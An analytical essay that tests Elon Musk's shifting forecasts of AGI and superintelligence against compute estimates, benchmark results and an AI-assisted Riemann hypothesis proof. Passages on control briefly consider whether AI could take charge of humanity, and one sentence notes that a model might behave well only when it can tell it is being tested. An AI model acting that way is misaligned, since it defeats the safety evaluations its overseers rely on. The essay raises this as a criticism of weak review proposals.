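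Those other models could be rivals' or later versions of Grok. This is awkward for someone who expected Grok 5 to be the smartest AI in the world by a significant margin, but it is possible if one follows his timetable. He expected Grok 5 by the end of March 2026, which left nine months for something better to appear. He also believed that AI was improving tenfold a year. Over nine months that comes to

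10^(9/12) ≈ 5.6 times.

Musk's two forecasts did not contradict each other. He could give Grok 5 a 10% chance of passing the threshold and still expect some AI to pass it by December if he thought that Grok 5 would probably miss, but by a factor of less than 5.6. His timetable and the rate of progress he assumed were both too optimistic.

The delay has changed this, because Grok 5 is now likely to come out in 2027, after the early date in Musk's forecasts. If another AI were smarter than any human by the end of 2026, and Grok 5 then surpassed every existing model as he expects, Grok 5 would also be AGI. So its chance can no longer be 10% while the chance for AI in general is 60%, unless Grok 5 comes out behind its rivals.

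## When AI would exceed all humans combined

When Musk defined superintelligence for the two congressmen in July 2023, he treated outdoing all of humanity as a harder goal and gave no date for it. In March 2024 he gave 2029 as the date, and he has made at least nine more dated statements about it since.

| When and where | What Musk said | Implied date |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024, post on X | "By 2029, AI is probably smarter than all humans combined" | 2029 |
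| April 2024, Tangen interview | "will probably exceed all humans in five years" | April 2029 |
| October 2024, Riyadh | probably three years after AI can do anything one human can | October 2028 to October 2029 |
| December 2024, post on X | possibly 2027 or 2028, and "~100%" by 2030 | 2027 to 2030 |
| September 2025, *All-In* | by 2030 (reporter's paraphrase) | 2030 |
| October 2025 | three to five years | October 2028 to October 2030 |
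| December 2025, *Moonshots* | "I'm confident that by 2030" | 2030 |
| January 2026, Davos | 2030 or 2031 | 2030 or 2031 |
| 22 June 2026 | four or five years | June 2030 to June 2031 |
| July 2026, *The Economist* | "Roughly five years is my guess" | July 2031 |

Inquirer Tech quoted the March 2024 post, and Fortune (2024) reported the remark in Riyadh. The *All-In* date comes from TelecomLive's *Elon Musk predicts big on AI*, and the *Moonshots* quotation comes from a later Fortune article.

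None of these forecasts has fallen due, but they don't all agree. The most confident is the December 2024 post, in which Musk put the probability that AI would surpass everyone together by 2030 at "~100%", according to Novyny.LIVE's *Elon Musk predicts that AI will surpass humans*. That leaves almost no room for July 2031, the date he now gives. If AI passes the threshold in July 2031, his latest guess will be exactly right, but the December post, read as 99%, will have a Brier score of

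(0.99 − 0)² ≈ 0.98,

which is almost the worst possible.

In Riyadh, Musk gave a gap between the two thresholds instead of a date. At the tenfold yearly improvement he claimed there, three years means a thousandfold improvement. There are about eight billion people, so AI would already need to equal

8 billion ÷ 1,000 = 8 million people

when it first matched one. This is less strange than it sounds, because a company could run many copies.

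Another statement is too vague for the table. In March 2026 Musk replied to a video claiming that humanity had three years left, saying that AI surpassing human intelligence in roughly three years sounded about right, according to Gizchina's *Elon Musk Says AI Will Surpass Human Intelligence Within Three Years* (2026). If he meant all humans combined, he had moved the date up to early 2029 from the 2030 or 2031 he gave at Davos two months earlier. If he meant any single human, his new date was well after 2027, the latest he gave at Davos. He may not have thought hard about the reply.

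### What the claim could mean

Teslarati quoted Musk as telling Tangen in April 2024 that the "total amount of, sort of, sentient compute" of AI would probably exceed all humans. "Compute" means computing power, but "sentient" normally means able to feel, and counting chips cannot show whether a computer feels anything. Business Insider suggested that the phrase might refer to AI thinking and acting independently. The Irish Times reported a different claim, a forecast about AI's "capabilities".

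He most likely meant computing power used for something like thought, because, according to DailyAI, he had just described how fast the number of AI computers was growing. One can test that claim by multiplying an estimate of a brain's computing power by the number of people and comparing the result with the total computing power of the world's AI chips.

One could instead say that AI has passed humanity when it does more than half of the world's mental work, but mental work is hard to measure. Counting words would favour AI, which can write a thousand mediocre reports in the time a person takes to write one good one. Measuring work by its market value would understate AI's share, because once AI makes translation nearly free, translation adds very little to the economic statistics, however much of it AI does.

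In an interview recorded in August 2026, Musk told the writer Walter Isaacson that digital superintelligence might raise the world's output of goods and services by 20% to 30%, according to 快科技's *马斯克发出惊人预言* (2026). Robots and infrastructure in space could add more. So without robots, he expects output to grow far less than intelligence. The increase would still be a huge boom, but nobody could tell from the size of the economy whether AI had overtaken humanity.

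The most demanding version of the claim is that AI could outperform all humans working together, with all their laboratories and computers. Musk came closest to saying this in the *Economist* interview, when he said there would not be "anything that AI can't do better than humans", except perhaps being human. A suitable test would use problems that the world's experts have long failed to solve. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis after 167 years is one such success, though a mathematician guided the early work and only a tiny share of humanity had ever tried to prove it. AI would have to do as well in every other field, including fields such as diplomacy, where nobody can arrange a contest between AI and humanity.

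Adding up IQ scores doesn't measure combined intelligence either, because a score only ranks a person against other people. Someone who scores 140 is not twice as intelligent as someone who scores 70, and two people who each score 100 don't have a combined IQ of 200. How much people gain by working together also depends on the task. A surgical team can perform an operation that no member could do alone, while a thousand people solving the same crossword mostly duplicate one another's work. Copies of a single AI model would probably duplicate more than people do, since they start with the same knowledge and blind spots.

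Josh Bersin, who writes about the workplace, objected to Musk's use of the word "intelligence". In *Elon Musk Believes AI Will Exceed Human Intelligence In Five Years*, he argued that serious thinkers have always taken intelligence to include judgement and dealing with uncertainty, not just recalling and using facts. That is a good reason not to treat exam scores as intelligence, but AI might come to have good judgement too. Bersin also wrote that "being human" is what intelligence is all about. By that definition, Musk's forecast is false whatever AI can do, but Musk had already excluded being human from his forecast.

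### Comparing brains with chips

Only the claim about computing power can be checked with existing numbers. The best-known estimate for the brain comes from Carlsmith (2020), in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, written for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. He consulted more than 30 experts and considered four methods:

- estimating what it would take to model the brain's mechanisms closely enough to reproduce its abilities
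- scaling up from a part of the brain that computers can already imitate, such as the retina
- using the brain's energy supply and the laws of physics to set an upper limit
- using the amount of communication within the brain as a clue

Carlsmith concluded that 10^15 operations a second, each a simple piece of arithmetic, is more likely than not enough to match a brain, given the right software. He found anything from 10^13 to 10^17 plausible, and put the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10%. At his central figure, humanity's total is

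8 × 10^9 people × 10^15 = 8 × 10^24 operations a second.

Epoch AI measures the world's AI chips in H100-equivalents. As Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* explains, it divides the number of low-precision operations a chip can do each second by the number an Nvidia H100 can do. An H100 can do about 2 × 10^15. The world had 20.2 million H100-equivalents on 31 March 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI Data Center*, so the total was

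20.2 million × 2 × 10^15 ≈ 4 × 10^22 operations a second.

By this measure the world's AI chips equalled about 40 million brains, roughly the population of Canada, and humanity was ahead by a factor of 200. If computing power grows g times a year, AI draws level after

log 200 ÷ log g years.

Epoch AI's recent measurements of g are below the average since 2022, which is 3.3 times a year. Epoch AI estimated that the world's stock tripled in 2025, and its *Data Insights* gave the latest yearly figure as 2.6 times in November 2026. Counting from March 2026, AI would take 4.4 years to exceed all humans combined at 3.3 times a year, and 5.5 years at 2.6 times. At tenfold yearly growth, the minimum Musk gave Tangen, it would take 2.3 years.

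| Operations a second to match one brain | Humanity's lead in March 2026 | Level at 2.6 times a year | Level at 3.3 times a year | Level at Musk's 10 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 2 times | December 2026 | October 2026 | July 2026 |
| 10^15 | 200 times | October 2031 | September 2030 | July 2028 |
| 10^17 | 20,000 times | August 2036 | July 2034 | July 2030 |

Musk's latest date, July 2031, falls between the two dates that Epoch AI's growth rates give for Carlsmith's central estimate, so it is quite reasonable as a forecast about computing power. It fits much less well with tenfold growth, which would make the date three years earlier.

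The same check works for the forecast he gave Tangen. If computing power grew 3.3 times a year over the two years to March 2026, humanity's lead in spring 2024 was about

200 × 3.3² ≈ 2,200 times.

To close that gap in five years, computing power had to grow about 4.7-fold a year, less than half of Musk's slowest rate. His date and tenfold annual growth are consistent if a brain needs about 4.5 × 10^16 operations a second, which is within Carlsmith's range. Musk did not say what figure he assumed.

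Errors in the brain estimate have a fairly small effect on the date. If the estimate is wrong by a factor of a hundred, the date moves by 4.8 years at the latest growth rate, 3.9 years at 3.3 times a year and two years at tenfold annual growth. With the low estimate, AI has either just matched humanity or is about to. Carlsmith thought the true requirement was unlikely to exceed 10^21 operations a second, and even at that level the date would be 2046 at the latest growth rate.

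Errors in the chip count matter even less. Most of Epoch AI's estimates could be too high or too low by a factor of about 1.5, which would move the date by about five months. Its total also includes delivered chips that nobody has switched on yet, and assumes that chips reach their specified performance, which they don't always do in practice. But Epoch AI also found that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6 times in a year, much faster than the raw number of operations. If that growth rate were the right one to use, AI would match all humans combined in September 2029.

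The growth rate is harder to be sure of, because growth this fast may run out of electricity. A lead of 200 times means that AI needs the equivalent of about four billion H100s. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and a data centre needs roughly twice what its chips use, so the total would be

4 billion × 700 watts × 2 = 5.6 trillion watts.

The world generates about 3.5 trillion watts of electricity on average. The brains of eight billion people use about 0.16 trillion, at 20 watts each. To match those brains using a tenth of today's electricity, chips would have to do 16 times as much work per watt as an H100. Newer chips are more efficient, and Musk plans to put data centres in space, but anyone who extends the present trend to 2031 is assuming that the problems of efficiency and power supply will be solved by then.

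In 2031 the world's AI chips could have more raw computing power than all human brains and still be unable to do some ordinary jobs. Carlsmith noted that in 2020 the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku could do about 4 × 10^17 operations a second, four times the top of his plausible range for a brain. It was nowhere near as capable as a person, because nobody had the software. He warned that the right software may be very hard to create, that training a system takes far more computing power than running it, and that a computer also needs enough memory and fast enough access to it.

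### The Economist interview

Musk gave his July 2026 forecast to Zanny Minton Beddoes, *The Economist*'s editor-in-chief. He said the most likely outcome would then be "an age of amazing abundance" in which people could have anything they could think of, though something like a global thermonuclear war could prevent it. He invited viewers to check his prediction in 2036. The quotations come from a transcript, *Elon Musk on AI* (2026), which sometimes assigns a line to the wrong speaker.

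The Economist reported that Musk expected AI and robots to do most jobs, making work optional, and money to become irrelevant within ten years. He thought governments should send people cheques until then, because machines would produce so much that falling prices would be a bigger problem than rising ones. Fortune (2026) reported that people online quickly mocked the claim about money.

Goods could plausibly become very cheap if robots can build more robots. Money would still be useful for allocating things that stay scarce however many robots there are, such as houses overlooking a particular beach. *The Economist* also pointed out that Musk's optimism serves his interests, as his companies are building the AI and the robots.

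He was much less hopeful about control. When Minton Beddoes asked whether he was sure that humans would no longer be in charge in ten years, he said it was "unlikely" that they would still be in charge. He compared people to chimpanzees, which nobody can imagine ruling humans, and said AI would be further above people than people are above chimpanzees. In the interview with Isaacson two weeks later, he repeated the comparison for AI whose total intelligence was a million times that of all biological life.

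The ten-year date does not follow from these numbers. If AI's computing power matched humanity's in July 2031 and kept growing 2.6-fold a year, it would be about 120 times humanity's by July 2036 and would reach a million times around the beginning of 2046. Even with tenfold annual growth, it would not reach a million times until 2037.

Total intelligence is also a poor guide to who is in control. A few thousand officials can govern a country of 80 million people, who have far more brainpower in total, because the officials can coordinate and command the police and the army. AI could exceed humanity in total intelligence and still consist of thousands of separate systems that follow instructions. It could also take control with much less than half the total if a single system were good enough at planning and persuasion. Control depends on how capable individual systems are, whether they act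 together and what people have put them in charge of.

Musk told Isaacson that AI might have little interest in ruling people, just as people don't usually go into the forest to interfere with chimpanzees. The comparison is less reassuring than he intended, since chimpanzees are endangered partly because people clear their forests for farms and timber, without any wish to rule them. Musk hopes AI will seek the truth and be curious, and so prefer to see humanity flourish and spread to other planets. He did not explain why a curious AI would protect people instead of just studying them.

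Minton Beddoes said Musk had once sounded worried about a 10% to 20% chance that killer robots would wipe out humanity, but now seemed relaxed. In Riyadh he had given the same range for AI going "bad", which could also cover lesser disasters. Musk replied that the risk was "not zero", but that he had decided to look on the bright side because he saw no way to stop the progress of AI and robots. Even if there were a stop button, he said, "we probably shouldn't press it". Asked whether he still put the risk at 10% to 20%, he talked about the eventual heat death of the universe, which he said made life "all about the journey".

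She pointed out that ten years is not very long, and asked whether Musk would board one of his own rockets if it had a 10% to 20% chance of exploding and killing him. According to the transcript, he answered, "Yes, but you can't do anything about it." This could mean that he would fly, or that the comparison fails because everyone already faces the risk from AI. He then said the only thing to do was make the bad outcome less likely.

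Musk's reasoning has a gap. Abundance can be the most likely outcome and still not be worth a 10% chance of extinction, just as most people would refuse a flight with a 90% chance of arriving safely. His best reply is that he can't stop the industry alone. But he also conceded that he had unintentionally sped up AI progress by helping to create OpenAI and, indirectly, Anthropic, whose founders came from OpenAI. He therefore has more influence over the risk than he suggests.

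To reduce the danger, he proposed that the leading companies, including Chinese ones, hold a call every few weeks to discuss safety and have a week or two to examine one another's new models before release. According to Fortune, governments would step in only if a company failed to deal with a problem that a rival had flagged. He doubted that officials without deep technical knowledge could judge whether a model was safe, but thought that "the competitors can keep each other honest" (quoted in Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*).

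Competitors have the skills to find faults and a motive to report them, but they also have a motive to exaggerate faults to delay a rival, and to ignore any that their own models share. A week or two is enough time to find out whether a model helps people build weapons, but it may be too short to find out whether the model behaves well only because it can tell that someone is testing it. If Musk is right about the next ten years, that second kind of fault matters most.

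## Late 2026: from "the end of next year" to "has arrived"

On 31 August 2026 Musk told Guillermo Rauch, who runs the software company Vercel, in a reply on X that by the end of 2027 AI would be able to do "anything digital (that doesn't require shaping atoms) at a superhuman level". Marcus quoted the post. The deadline was 16 months away, and Musk left out the "might" he had used at Davos.

The claim is narrower than "smarter than any human, at anything", because it leaves out physical tasks such as cooking a meal or mending a pipe. Otherwise it is just as demanding. Writing a film score, auditing a bank and designing a video game are all digital tasks, so AI would have to do them better than the best composer, auditor and game designer. Musk also wrote "do" where he had usually written "smarter", which makes the claim easier to check. An AI could be smarter than any human and still do a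 job badly, for example because it forgot every conversation overnight.

He had already separated digital from physical work in March, when he predicted that Tesla would be one of the first companies to reach AGI and probably the first to put it in "humanoid/atom-shaping form", according to Sherwood News.

Marcus read the August post as the April 2024 forecast with the date pushed back from 2025 to 2027. That is a fair comparison with 2024, but Musk had already set 2027 as the limit at Davos, and in August he only dropped the earlier date of 2026. Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars, as he had in 2024, and again got no reply.

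### The date he gave in court

Musk had already named 2027 under oath in late April 2026, as the first witness in his lawsuit against OpenAI in Oakland, California. When his lawyer asked for his views on AI, he said he expected it to be "smarter than any human" as soon as the next year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Frances Wang's *Musk v. Altman live updates* (2026) carried an Associated Press report with the same date, in which Musk described AGI as AI that is "as smart as any human" and said "we are getting close to that point".

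Three months earlier, at Davos, he had said AI might reach that level by the end of 2026. In court, the earliest date he gave was 2027. Two separate reports give that date, though both paraphrase him.

The oath adds little weight to the date, since an honest forecast is not perjury if it fails. But Musk had some reason to give an early date in court. He was accusing his former partners of diverting a charity that they had founded to develop AGI safely, and the accusation mattered more the closer AGI was. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist whom Musk's side had hired as an expert witness, told the jury that the first company to develop AGI would have a very big advantage. Musk still gave a later date than he had in January, so it may have been the more careful estimate of the two.

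"As soon as next year" gives only an earliest date, so the testimony wouldn't be wrong if AI took longer. It would be wrong if AI became smarter than any human in 2026, and seven months later Musk seemed to announce that it had.

### What he posted on 22 November

"Unequivocal super intelligence has arrived," Musk wrote on X on 22 November 2026. "Welcome to the Singularity." Fortune (2026) defined the singularity as the hypothetical point at which AI surpasses human intelligence and control and begins to improve itself.

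Musk had made the claim in the second half of the post before. At the end of January the investor Bill Lee wrote "We're in the singularity" about Moltbook, a social network for AI programs, and Musk answered "Yeah." A day later he more cautiously called it "just the very early stages". Later in the year he made the claim again, pointing to AI systems that had hacked into outside computers and solved open problems in mathematics, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk and Sam Altman claim we've reached the AI singularity*. In November he added the claim that superintelligence already exists.

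According to a forum post by srmanuel (2026) in *Welcome to the Singularity*, Musk was replying to Liv Boeree, a former professional poker player who makes videos about science and AI. The post does not quote her message. *Super Intelligence in het StamCafé* (2026), on the Dutch site GeenStijl, presented the declaration as his response to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had come out two days earlier. The Israeli site Walla also linked the two.

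They are probably right, because Musk had been writing about the proof that day. 凤凰网's *马斯克回应“黎曼猜想”或被AI攻克* (2026) reported a post in which he explained the proof's practical value and called it, in the Chinese translation, another stunning achievement of superintelligence. The report appeared at 04:59 UTC, and Musk posted the declaration more than six hours later, at about 11:27 UTC, according to the time encoded in its X post number. The word "another" also suggests that he thought superintelligence had arrived before the proof.

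Two more of his posts from that Sunday show how loosely he was using these words. In one, he wrote "Welcome to the singularity" about version 15 of Tesla's driver-assistance software, which the company claimed was 25 times safer, according to srmanuel. A safer car does not show that AI has escaped human control. In the other, he described superintelligence (SI) as something SpaceX would use later, saying that a landing had not used AI, "but we will be using a lot of SI in the future", as quoted by Giella (2026) in *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans*.

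A competitor's model produced the proof, so Musk gained little from this for Grok. That makes it more likely that he was sincerely impressed.

### The definition reported in December

On 7 December, EconoTimes' *Musk Sets Riemann Hypothesis Proof as AI Superintelligence Test* reported that Musk considered that a successful proof would meet his definition of superintelligence, because it would be beyond current human ability. The article only paraphrases the remark and cites no interview, speech or post. The nearest first-hand statement is his 22 November post calling the proof an achievement of superintelligence, which implies much the same but doesn't define the term.

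EconoTimes also wrote that the hypothesis remained unresolved and that Alpöge had published a draft "last week". By then the proof was 17 days old, and the community behind the proof-checking language Lean had certified it on 21 November. The outdated "last week" suggests that the article used material from late November, so Musk may have made the remark within days of his declaration.

The definition is far weaker than the one he gave in 2023. If one result beyond human ability is enough, superintelligence is decades old, since the best chess computers have outplayed every human for about twenty years and pocket calculators are better than anyone at long division. Even if the result has to be the solution to a great unsolved problem, November's was not the first. VentureBeat noted that in September OpenAI had announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, also one of the most famous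 in mathematics.

Musk has since used "superintelligence" loosely. In an interview that *Tablet* magazine released on 1 December, he said superintelligence was already better at conversation than most people, according to a Chinese translation in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026). "Most people" is a much lower standard than "any human". Elsewhere in the interview he discussed what would happen once digital superintelligence appeared, and described it as orders of magnitude more intelligent than all humans together. He was therefore using the word both for today's chatbots and for something that does not exist yet.

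### The proof

The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes can differ from a smooth formula's estimate. Up to 10^24, for example, it guarantees that the estimate is off by less than one part in eight billion. Musk explained the practical value correctly. Mathematicians had proved many theorems by assuming the hypothesis, and those theorems no longer depend on that assumption.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. He wrote that he guided the AI through it and that then, in words Giella quoted, "Claude began to leave me in awe". On 20 November he released about 17 million lines of Lean code, in some 175,000 files and modules, but no ordinary paper.

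A computer can check a proof of that size because Lean reduces every step to a few fixed rules of logic. The check could still mislead if the checking program had a bug, the author had added an extra assumption, or the formal statement differed from the real hypothesis. Lean's community ruled out all three. Andrew Sutherland of MIT and others ran the proof through independent checkers, which showed that it used only Lean's standard axioms, and the statement matched the version of the hypothesis that the community had already vetted. Luke Sernau and collaborators then cut the proof to about 76,000 lines, less than 0.5% of its original length, and that version also passed.

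Few people had expected the proof so soon. In a passage Mowshowitz quoted, Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about the dangers of AI for more than two decades, wrote that a week earlier forecasters still expected one in 2035.

### Musk's definitions, one at a time

| Musk's standard | When he used it | Met by early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|
| has solved at least one fundamental question | July 2023 | yes, with human guidance |
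| smarter than any human, at anything | July 2023 | no |
| can do anything a human with a computer can do | October 2025 | almost certainly not |
| can do anything digital at a superhuman level | August 2026 | almost certainly not |

In July 2023 Musk asked where the machine's solution to the Riemann hypothesis was. It now exists, and the problem was a hard one. The remaining doubt is whether AI deserves the credit, since a professional mathematician steered the work. But Musk had not ruled out help, and mathematicians who prove a theorem with a colleague still count as having solved it. AI has therefore passed his test of solving a fundamental question, though this does not make Claude an AGI by his standards, since he set the test only as a minimum.

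**Smarter than any human, at anything.** Alpöge's guidance matters much more by this standard. If Claude were better than every mathematician at all of mathematics, it would also be better at choosing how to approach a problem, and a human guide would only have slowed it down.

A colleague of the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, who writes about AI risk, raised the related objection that AI was incapable of real creativity because it had never come up with a question as good as the Riemann hypothesis. Häggström (2026), in *On creativity, the Riemann hypothesis, powers of two and the death machine*, called this moving the goalposts. He has a good case if the issue is whether AI can be creative, because hardly any human has posed such a question either. But the objection is fair under Musk's definition, which compares AI with the best human at each thing, because Bernhard Riemann did pose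 such a question.

**Computer work and "anything digital".** Doing everything digital better than people is the harder of the last two standards, because it includes doing whatever a person with a computer can do. An AI that fails the easier standard therefore fails both. The Riemann proof is weak evidence that AI has met either. Yudkowsky thought the methods behind it should make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Claude could use Lean to check whether each step of its reasoning was valid, but an AI has no comparable way to check whether a client will like a logo or whether a report answers the question the manager meant to ask.

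### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index, which the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published in October 2025, is a better test of computer work. It uses 240 projects that freelancers had already completed, together worth more than $140,000, in fields including video animation, architecture, product design, game development and data analysis. Half had taken more than about 11 hours.

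Each AI agent received the same instructions and files as the freelancer. Human evaluators then compared the two results and decided whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work as at least as good as the freelancer's. An agent's automation rate is the share of projects that passed.

The best agent at launch, Manus, succeeded on six of the 240 projects (2.5%). Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each succeeded on five, and GPT-5 on four. Many of the failures were basic, such as damaged files, missing parts or work that looked amateurish. Models of the same generation were doing very well in exams, so exam results were a poor guide to whether a model could finish a job.

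Those agents are now more than a year old, and 2.5% is not a fair estimate of what AI can do today. One can still ask how fast the rate would have to rise. Musk has said that AI improves about tenfold a year. If the automation rate itself had grown that fast, then by the end of December 2026, 14 months after the launch, it would be

2.5% × 10^(14/12) ≈ 37%.

The success rate would reach 100% in about June 2027. That fits his August forecast fairly well, though success rates usually rise more slowly once only the hardest cases remain. Even at the pace Musk claims, AI would fail at most of these projects at the end of 2026.

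A perfect score would not fully meet his definition either, because the index leaves out projects that require teamwork or talking to the client along the way. People routinely do both at a computer.

### Who accepted the declaration, and who did not

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta and a founder of Scale AI, was the best-known person to agree, or nearly agree, with Musk. Later on 22 November he wrote that superintelligence "is arriving", not that it "has arrived". Lichtenberg (2026), in *‘Superintelligence is arriving’*, quoted his view that building an atomic bomb was "a homework problem" compared with the Riemann hypothesis. Wang expected AI models to become intelligent enough to automate all AI research. He wrote that the remaining obstacles were no longer intelligence but "domain-specific know-how, plumbing, and experimentation".

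This is the most useful defence of Musk's post, because it separates being smart from being able to do the job. If Wang is right, AI may already have the intelligence and lack only the connections to other software, the trade knowledge and the practice. But a good accountant has all of those, so if AI lacks them, it can't yet do everything a human with a computer can do. Meta expects to spend at least $135 billion in 2026, mostly to build AI, which gives Wang a reason to believe that superintelligence is close. But he also warned that people might be unable to control a superintelligence far more capable than themselves, and denied that the industry had to build one.

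Yudkowsky took the proof as seriously as anyone, but even he did not go as far as Musk. He compared the proof to a company announcing that it had made a million tons of uranium enriched to 15%, when weapons need about 90%. In this comparison, the weapons-grade uranium does not exist yet, but the process that would produce it is running. VentureBeat wrote that the world was not yet in a "post-human Singularity" but that AI had clearly crossed a threshold.

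Stewartson (2026), in *Mathocalypse*, dismissed the proofs as brute force. In his account, thousands of chatbots try endless combinations of existing mathematics until one of them works. Computing power certainly helped, but blind search cannot explain the result. If a proof had only 100 steps, with ten options at each, there would be

10^100

possible proofs, far more than there are atoms in the visible universe. The Riemann proof is vastly longer than that. Claude must have been good at telling which steps were promising, and that is a large part of what people mean by mathematical talent.

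Marcus had given a stronger reason for doubt in August, before the proof. In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, he argued that intelligence has many dimensions, that AI has advanced a lot on some and much less on others, and that there will probably be no single moment that later generations call the singularity. The Riemann proof is consistent with his argument because it is an enormous advance in a subject where machines can check the answers.

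Others changed their dates. On 25 November Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, brought forward a forecast he had held for nearly two decades, according to VentureBeat. People who revise a forecast evidently think the event has not happened yet.

### The forecast for the end of 2026

At Davos, Musk had said "we might have AI that is smarter than any human" by the end of 2026, a statement that The Star's *Elon Musk says 'singularity' is here* (2026) quoted in full. Whether that comes true depends on what "smarter" means.

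In everyday speech, a smarter person does not have to be better at everything. Einstein was smarter than his tailor, even though the tailor was much better at making trousers. If AI counts as smarter than any human once it can solve problems that have defeated the cleverest people for generations, the forecast came true on 20 November, almost six weeks before its deadline. This is a fair reading because it matches how many people reacted to the proof. Someone who had predicted in January that AI would do this in 2026 would deserve a good deal of credit.

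Musk himself had set a stricter standard, "at anything", and he kept it when he promised superintelligence by the end of 2026 "for sure". By that standard the forecast is failing, with a little over three weeks left. In April even Musk gave 2027 as the earliest date, and in August he predicted only that AI would be superhuman at digital work by the end of 2027.

His scores depend heavily on the choice of reading. He gave no percentages, so the ones below are guesses at what his words meant.

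| Statement about 2026 | Assumed probability | Brier score on the strict reading | Brier score on the loose reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Y Combinator, June 2025: "for sure" | 95% | 0.90 | 0.0025 |
| *Moonshots*, December 2025: "I think" | 60% | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Davos, January 2026: "might" | 30% | 0.09 | 0.49 |

The loose reading makes his most confident statement defensible and his most cautious one seem too cautious. But it hardly applies to the forecast in the first row, because Musk had defined his term. That forecast, the firmest he has made about any AI milestone, will very likely prove clearly wrong.

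On *Moonshots* he may have meant only that AI would be able to do most computer work. The Remote Labor Index gives some reason to doubt that this has happened, though its freelance projects are harder than much office work. His Davos forecast stays open whatever happens this month, because its deadline is the end of 2027.

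## How far the dates moved, and why

Musk gave the end of 2025 as his date for AI smarter than any one person in 2024, and was naming the end of 2027 by August 2026. Before that he had moved the date in the other direction. One can compare these changes with a slippage rate:

slippage rate = months the date moved ÷ months between the two statements.

At a rate of 0, the forecaster keeps the same date and the wait gets a month shorter every month. At a rate of 1, the date moves a month later every month, so the event always seems equally far away. At rates in between, the event gets closer, but more slowly than the forecaster expected. A rate below 0 means the forecaster has moved the date earlier.

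In April 2024 Musk told Tangen that AI would pass the one-human threshold around the end of 2025. At Davos, 21 months later, his early date was the end of 2026, so the rate was

12 ÷ 21 ≈ 0.57.

Each month that passed therefore brought the event less than half a month closer. If the date kept slipping at that rate, the 11 months that remained at Davos would take

11 ÷ (1 − 0.57) ≈ 26 months,

and AI would pass the threshold around March 2028. Two statements are too few to support a forecast, but the sum shows how even a moderate rate can more than double a wait.

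His date for AI exceeding all humans combined slipped faster. He told Tangen it would take five years, and 27 months later he told *The Economist* it would take roughly five years, so the date moved 27 months in 27 months, a rate of 1. But "five years" is a round number, and if he meant anything from four and a half to five and a half years each time, the date moved by between 15 and 39 months, a rate of 0.6 to 1.4.

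Between July 2023 and April 2024, the dates had instead moved earlier. Musk's first forecast for superintelligence covered July 2028 to July 2029. Measured from the middle of that range, the date moved about three years earlier in nine months, a rate of −4 years per year. Part of this shift comes from comparing a late limit with a best guess, but the result is similar when measured from 2029, his best guess for AGI in the same week as that first forecast.

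| Statements compared | How far the date moved | Time between them | Slippage rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One human, July 2023 to April 2024 | 36 months earlier | 9 months | −4 |
| One human, March to December 2024 | no change | 9 months | 0 |
| One human, December 2024 to January 2026 | 12 months later | 13 months | 0.9 |
| One human, latest date allowed, April 2024 to January 2026 | 21 months later | 21 months | 1 |
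| One human, latest date allowed, January to August 2026 | no change | 7 months | 0 |
| All humans, April 2024 to July 2026 | 27 months later | 27 months | 1 |

The 0.57 figure averages two very different periods. Musk kept predicting the end of 2025 throughout 2024, then postponed the date by a year within about 13 months. His outer limit slipped faster than his early date, going from "within two years" in April 2024 to "no later than next year" at Davos.

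A predicted date can slip without showing in the table if the definition of the milestone also changes. The table gives a rate of 0 between January and August 2026 because Musk's limit stayed at the end of 2027. But at Davos in January he was talking about AI smarter than any human, and in August he was talking only about digital work. If the physical tasks he dropped will take until 2029, his date for the original milestone slipped by two years.

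A change of definition can also make a predicted date seem to move later or earlier. Comparing Musk's 2025 date for AI surpassing a single human with his 2031 date for AI surpassing all humans would suggest a delay of more than five years, but the two dates are for different events. If his declaration in November 2026 counts as the arrival of what he had forecast in August, the date moved 13 months earlier in under three months, mostly because he was using a weaker definition.

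A constant five-year wait does not have to be a mistake. Suppose AI could overtake humanity only through a lucky discovery, which was equally likely every year. The average wait would then stay the same until the discovery came, just as an old radioactive atom is no closer to decaying than a new one. Musk has never argued this way. He says that AI improves about tenfold a year, and over 27 months that makes it

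10^(27/12) ≈ 180 times

better. By his own figures, then, AI had improved 180-fold and the goal was no closer in time. He must have underestimated the distance in 2024, overestimated the progress since, or named five years both times without calculating anything.

### Promotion

In September 2026 Marcus argued that Musk keeps making the same prediction with the date "quietly" moved back, and that his errors are always in the direction that raises his companies' share prices. He saw no reason for Musk to stop as long as this worked and reporters did not object. His example was an article in *The Information* that repeated Musk's forecasts about a billion humanoid robots without examining his record. Marcus asked the roboticist Rodney Brooks about the robot forecast. Brooks called it a "hallucination" and said that no humanoid robot in use was anywhere near 1% as productive as a person.

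Marcus's complaint about the press is largely fair, though he understates the exceptions. Gizmodo and Electrek had both compared Musk's new dates with his old ones, and Marcus himself praised Minton Beddoes for challenging Musk.

The case for a commercial motive looks strong. SpaceX's share-sale prospectus put its total potential market at $28.5 trillion and attributed 93% of that to AI, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX Joins Battle for Control of $26.5 Trillion AI Market* (2026). Its AI division, which includes X, is still small and expensive. In the first quarter of 2026 the division brought in $818 million, or 17% of the company's revenue, but accounted for 76% of its capital spending. By SpaceX's own figures, the division had an operating loss of $2.5 billion that quarter, after losing $6.4 billion in 2025. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) noted that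 Twitter alone brought in about 50% more than that $818 million in the quarter before Musk bought it.

SpaceX wanted investors to value it at about $1.75 trillion, or about 94 times its 2025 revenue. Investors would pay that only if they expected much larger earnings soon, and Musk's predictions that AI will outdo everyone within a few years give them a reason to expect that. 24/7 Wall St.'s *SpaceX Just Told the SEC What Could Crash Its Stock Overnight* (2026) quotes the company's warning that his statements could have "a positive or negative impact" on its business or share price.

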